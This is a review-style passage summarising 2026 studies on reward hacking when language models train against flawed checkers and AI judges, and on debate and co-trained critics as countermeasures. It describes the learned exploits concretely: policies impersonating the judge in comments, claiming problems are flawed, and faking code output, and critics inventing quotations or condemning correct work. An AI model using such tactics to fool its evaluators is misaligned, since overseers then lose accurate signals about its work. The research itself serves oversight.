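In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with checkers whose rules never changed. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using an otherwise perfect checker with faults built in. When the checker also accepted answers close to the correct one, the share of wrong answers it approved rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500, and the models' accuracy stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Random mistakes mostly just slowed learning, because a policy can't learn to trigger them.

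The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer approved fewer wrong answers at first, but led to worse results than one that accepted them on both sides. A checker's errors can also become rarer during training. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false alarm rate began near 100%, but the rate fell quickly as a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

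Model judges show a similar drift on more realistic tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, while a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the panel more often before training (92% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini).

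Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters produced much the same rise under the weaker judge. Widening the gap in size therefore made little difference, but the judge's accuracy mattered a lot. A common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one of two requirements. The judge's mistakes became more frequent, but the proportion of each kind stayed nearly constant, so a breakdown by kind would not have shown the change.

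### A judge that starts out level with the policy

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate protects a weak judge during training, using competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

They compared three sources of reward:

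- In ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read the policy's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
- In debate, the judge also read a short critique. The same model learned both roles, and the critic earned whatever share of the votes the policy lost.
- As a ceiling, the policy trained directly on the answer key. The other two methods used the key only for evaluation.

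Kenton and colleagues call the judge weaker because it is a smaller, less capable model. They also measured its solve rate, which was 66.7% on held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that, so by solve rate the "weak" judge was at first the stronger model, but the policy overtook it after a little training. The policy had more room to improve from the start, which a solve rate measured before training can't show.

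The three methods reached these peaks on held-out problems:

| Source of reward | Peak solve rate |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues call this performance gap recovered (PGR), but their floor is the peak score under ordinary feedback, whereas Burns and colleagues used the weak model's own score. With the judge's 66.7% as the floor, ordinary feedback would have a PGR of 56% and debate 76%. The 45% is also imprecise, since a one-point error in debate's score would move it by 21 percentage points, and the ceiling comes from a single training run.

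With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then declined while reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

### How fast the policy exploited the judge

With the judge alone, the policy soon learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

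Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's decline with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which shows how closely verdicts match the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the approval example above, it would fall from 0.77 to 0.09. The judge's MCC fell steadily with ordinary feedback but held up for much longer with debate.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's size and training stayed the same, but the policy exploited it faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the policy reply to the critic slowed it further. With that extra turn, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's in ordinary debate but fell at about the same rate, and the policy's accuracy was nearly the same. Kenton and colleagues suggest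 that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, and a comparison made before training doesn't measure that rate.

The policy's starting accuracy was an equally poor predictor of its peak accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the policy to give wrong answers, it started far below its usual accuracy. Training still brought it close to its usual peak, because solving the problems earned more reward than following the instruction.

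The exploits may spread so easily because they work on many different questions. In an experiment with a fifth of the data, policies trained on the answer key generalised much less well to new problems, while those trained on the judge lost less of their reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each one. A policy might therefore learn to exploit a judge from relatively few examples.

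### A critic without a word limit

Debate worked only when the critic had to be brief, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post that shares the study's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the policy's accuracy collapsed.

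Even critics that wrote briefly became manipulative. They used bold type and capitals, and against the weakened judge they invented quotations from the policy's solution. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the answer. The word limit curbs the manipulation but may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

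This complicates the case for the critic-judge gap as a measure of how much a critic can help. A critic that is much better than the judge at recognising errors may also be much better at persuading the judge of errors that don't exist. A prompted critic may have little incentive to do this before training, but rewarding it for winning creates one.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment in which Qwen3-30B-A3B was both the policy and the critic, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, from another developer. In that experiment the gap was wide from the start, whereas in the Gemini pair it opened during training. The problems were also easier, and the policy could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

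Debate raised the policy's accuracy in that experiment too, by more than the small judge did alone. But in the longer form of debate, the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was the model the policy and critic had started from, so closing the initial gap in ability delayed the problem but didn't prevent it.

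A policy can improve while its judge gets worse because the two kinds of error affect learning differently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that with random errors the learning signal is proportional to

share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved.

In the approval example, this difference shrinks from 75 points to 5, so training rewards right answers only slightly more than wrong ones. If a harsh critic instead lowered approval to 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the judge would reject most right answers, but the difference would still be 30 points. The difference is only a rough guide, because a trained critic's influence isn't random. Carro and colleagues, who cite both debate experiments, consider preventing exploitation of the judge an unsolved problem.

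### Training the critic too

If the policy's errors change, the critic can train on the new ones. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, tested this with agents that shop online, do simulated household tasks and science experiments, and search for answers. The agents' typical failures changed between early, middle and late training. The table gives the scores of a Qwen3-4B policy after training:

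| Critic during training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Trained with the policy | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

The frozen critic was worse than no critic on two of the four tasks. With a larger policy, this happened only on the science task. Part of the trained critic's advantage may come from its extra training. But on the shopping task, the policy with the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later, as one would expect if the critic's advice had become outdated.

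A policy can also get better at using good critiques as it trains. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that a critique may be too difficult for an early policy to act on but useful to a later one. The critic's value can therefore rise during training even if its detection rate stays the same.

Li and colleagues trained their critic with a separate reward model that scored how much each critique improved the policy's work. Overseers of a more capable policy may not have such a reliable score. In the Gemini experiment, the critic's reward came from the judge it was supposed to help, so it learned whatever persuaded that judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on correct labels instead, it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. But it was slow to learn how to convince the frozen judge of the truth, so improving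 its detection rate would not have been enough.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than ordinary AI feedback, and concluded that training the critic was essential.

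The methods may explain the difference. Selection only picks from answers the policy already produces, whereas training can lead to new kinds of error that an unchanged critic handles badly. Arcadia Alignment's main test also had just 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit.

A critic smaller than the policy may also learn shortcuts during training, and a good held-out score doesn't rule this out. *TraceForge* (2026) first trained a smaller critic to tell genuine reasoning from a model's imitations. The critic learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out examples but gave the policy nothing useful to learn from, so *TraceForge* switched to a critic at least as large as the policy. However, the paper reports no figures for the failed version, and Kirchner and colleagues had successfully retrained much smaller judges on grade-school maths.

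### What to measure again

Once either model has trained, the detection rate needs to be measured again on the current policy's errors. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both of the overseer's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. But those two measurements can miss an important change in between. In the arithmetic experiment, the checker had failed almost completely after a tenth of the training. The medical policy trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge peaked on an outside benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Measuring at several points would show when the overseer began to fail and which version of the policy to keep.

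Each measurement needs new labels. If each estimate uses about 100 wrong answers and the policy is wrong 25% of the time, experts would have to check about 400 answers per measurement, or about 2,000 for five measurements. If the critic has been trained too, they also need to measure how often the judge rejects right answers after reading the critic's critiques.

Win rates are easier to collect, but they measure only how convincing each side is to the judge. Kenton and colleagues paired versions of the policy with slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The policy seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic after about 25%. But because the judge decided who won, either side could have become more convincing by exploiting the judge.

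Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign of trouble that needs no labels. They had the policy answer with the grading criteria in its prompt, then calculated the probability of it giving the same answers without the criteria. In all four of their main runs, this probability, relative to the probability with the criteria, peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. This measure can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't give a detection rate.

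A stronger model can supply the missing labels if the policy hasn't also learned to fool that model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that didn't reason scored higher and higher with those judges but eventually lower with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the gold-standard judge, but according to Gupta and Joshi, they earned those scores partly by fooling it.
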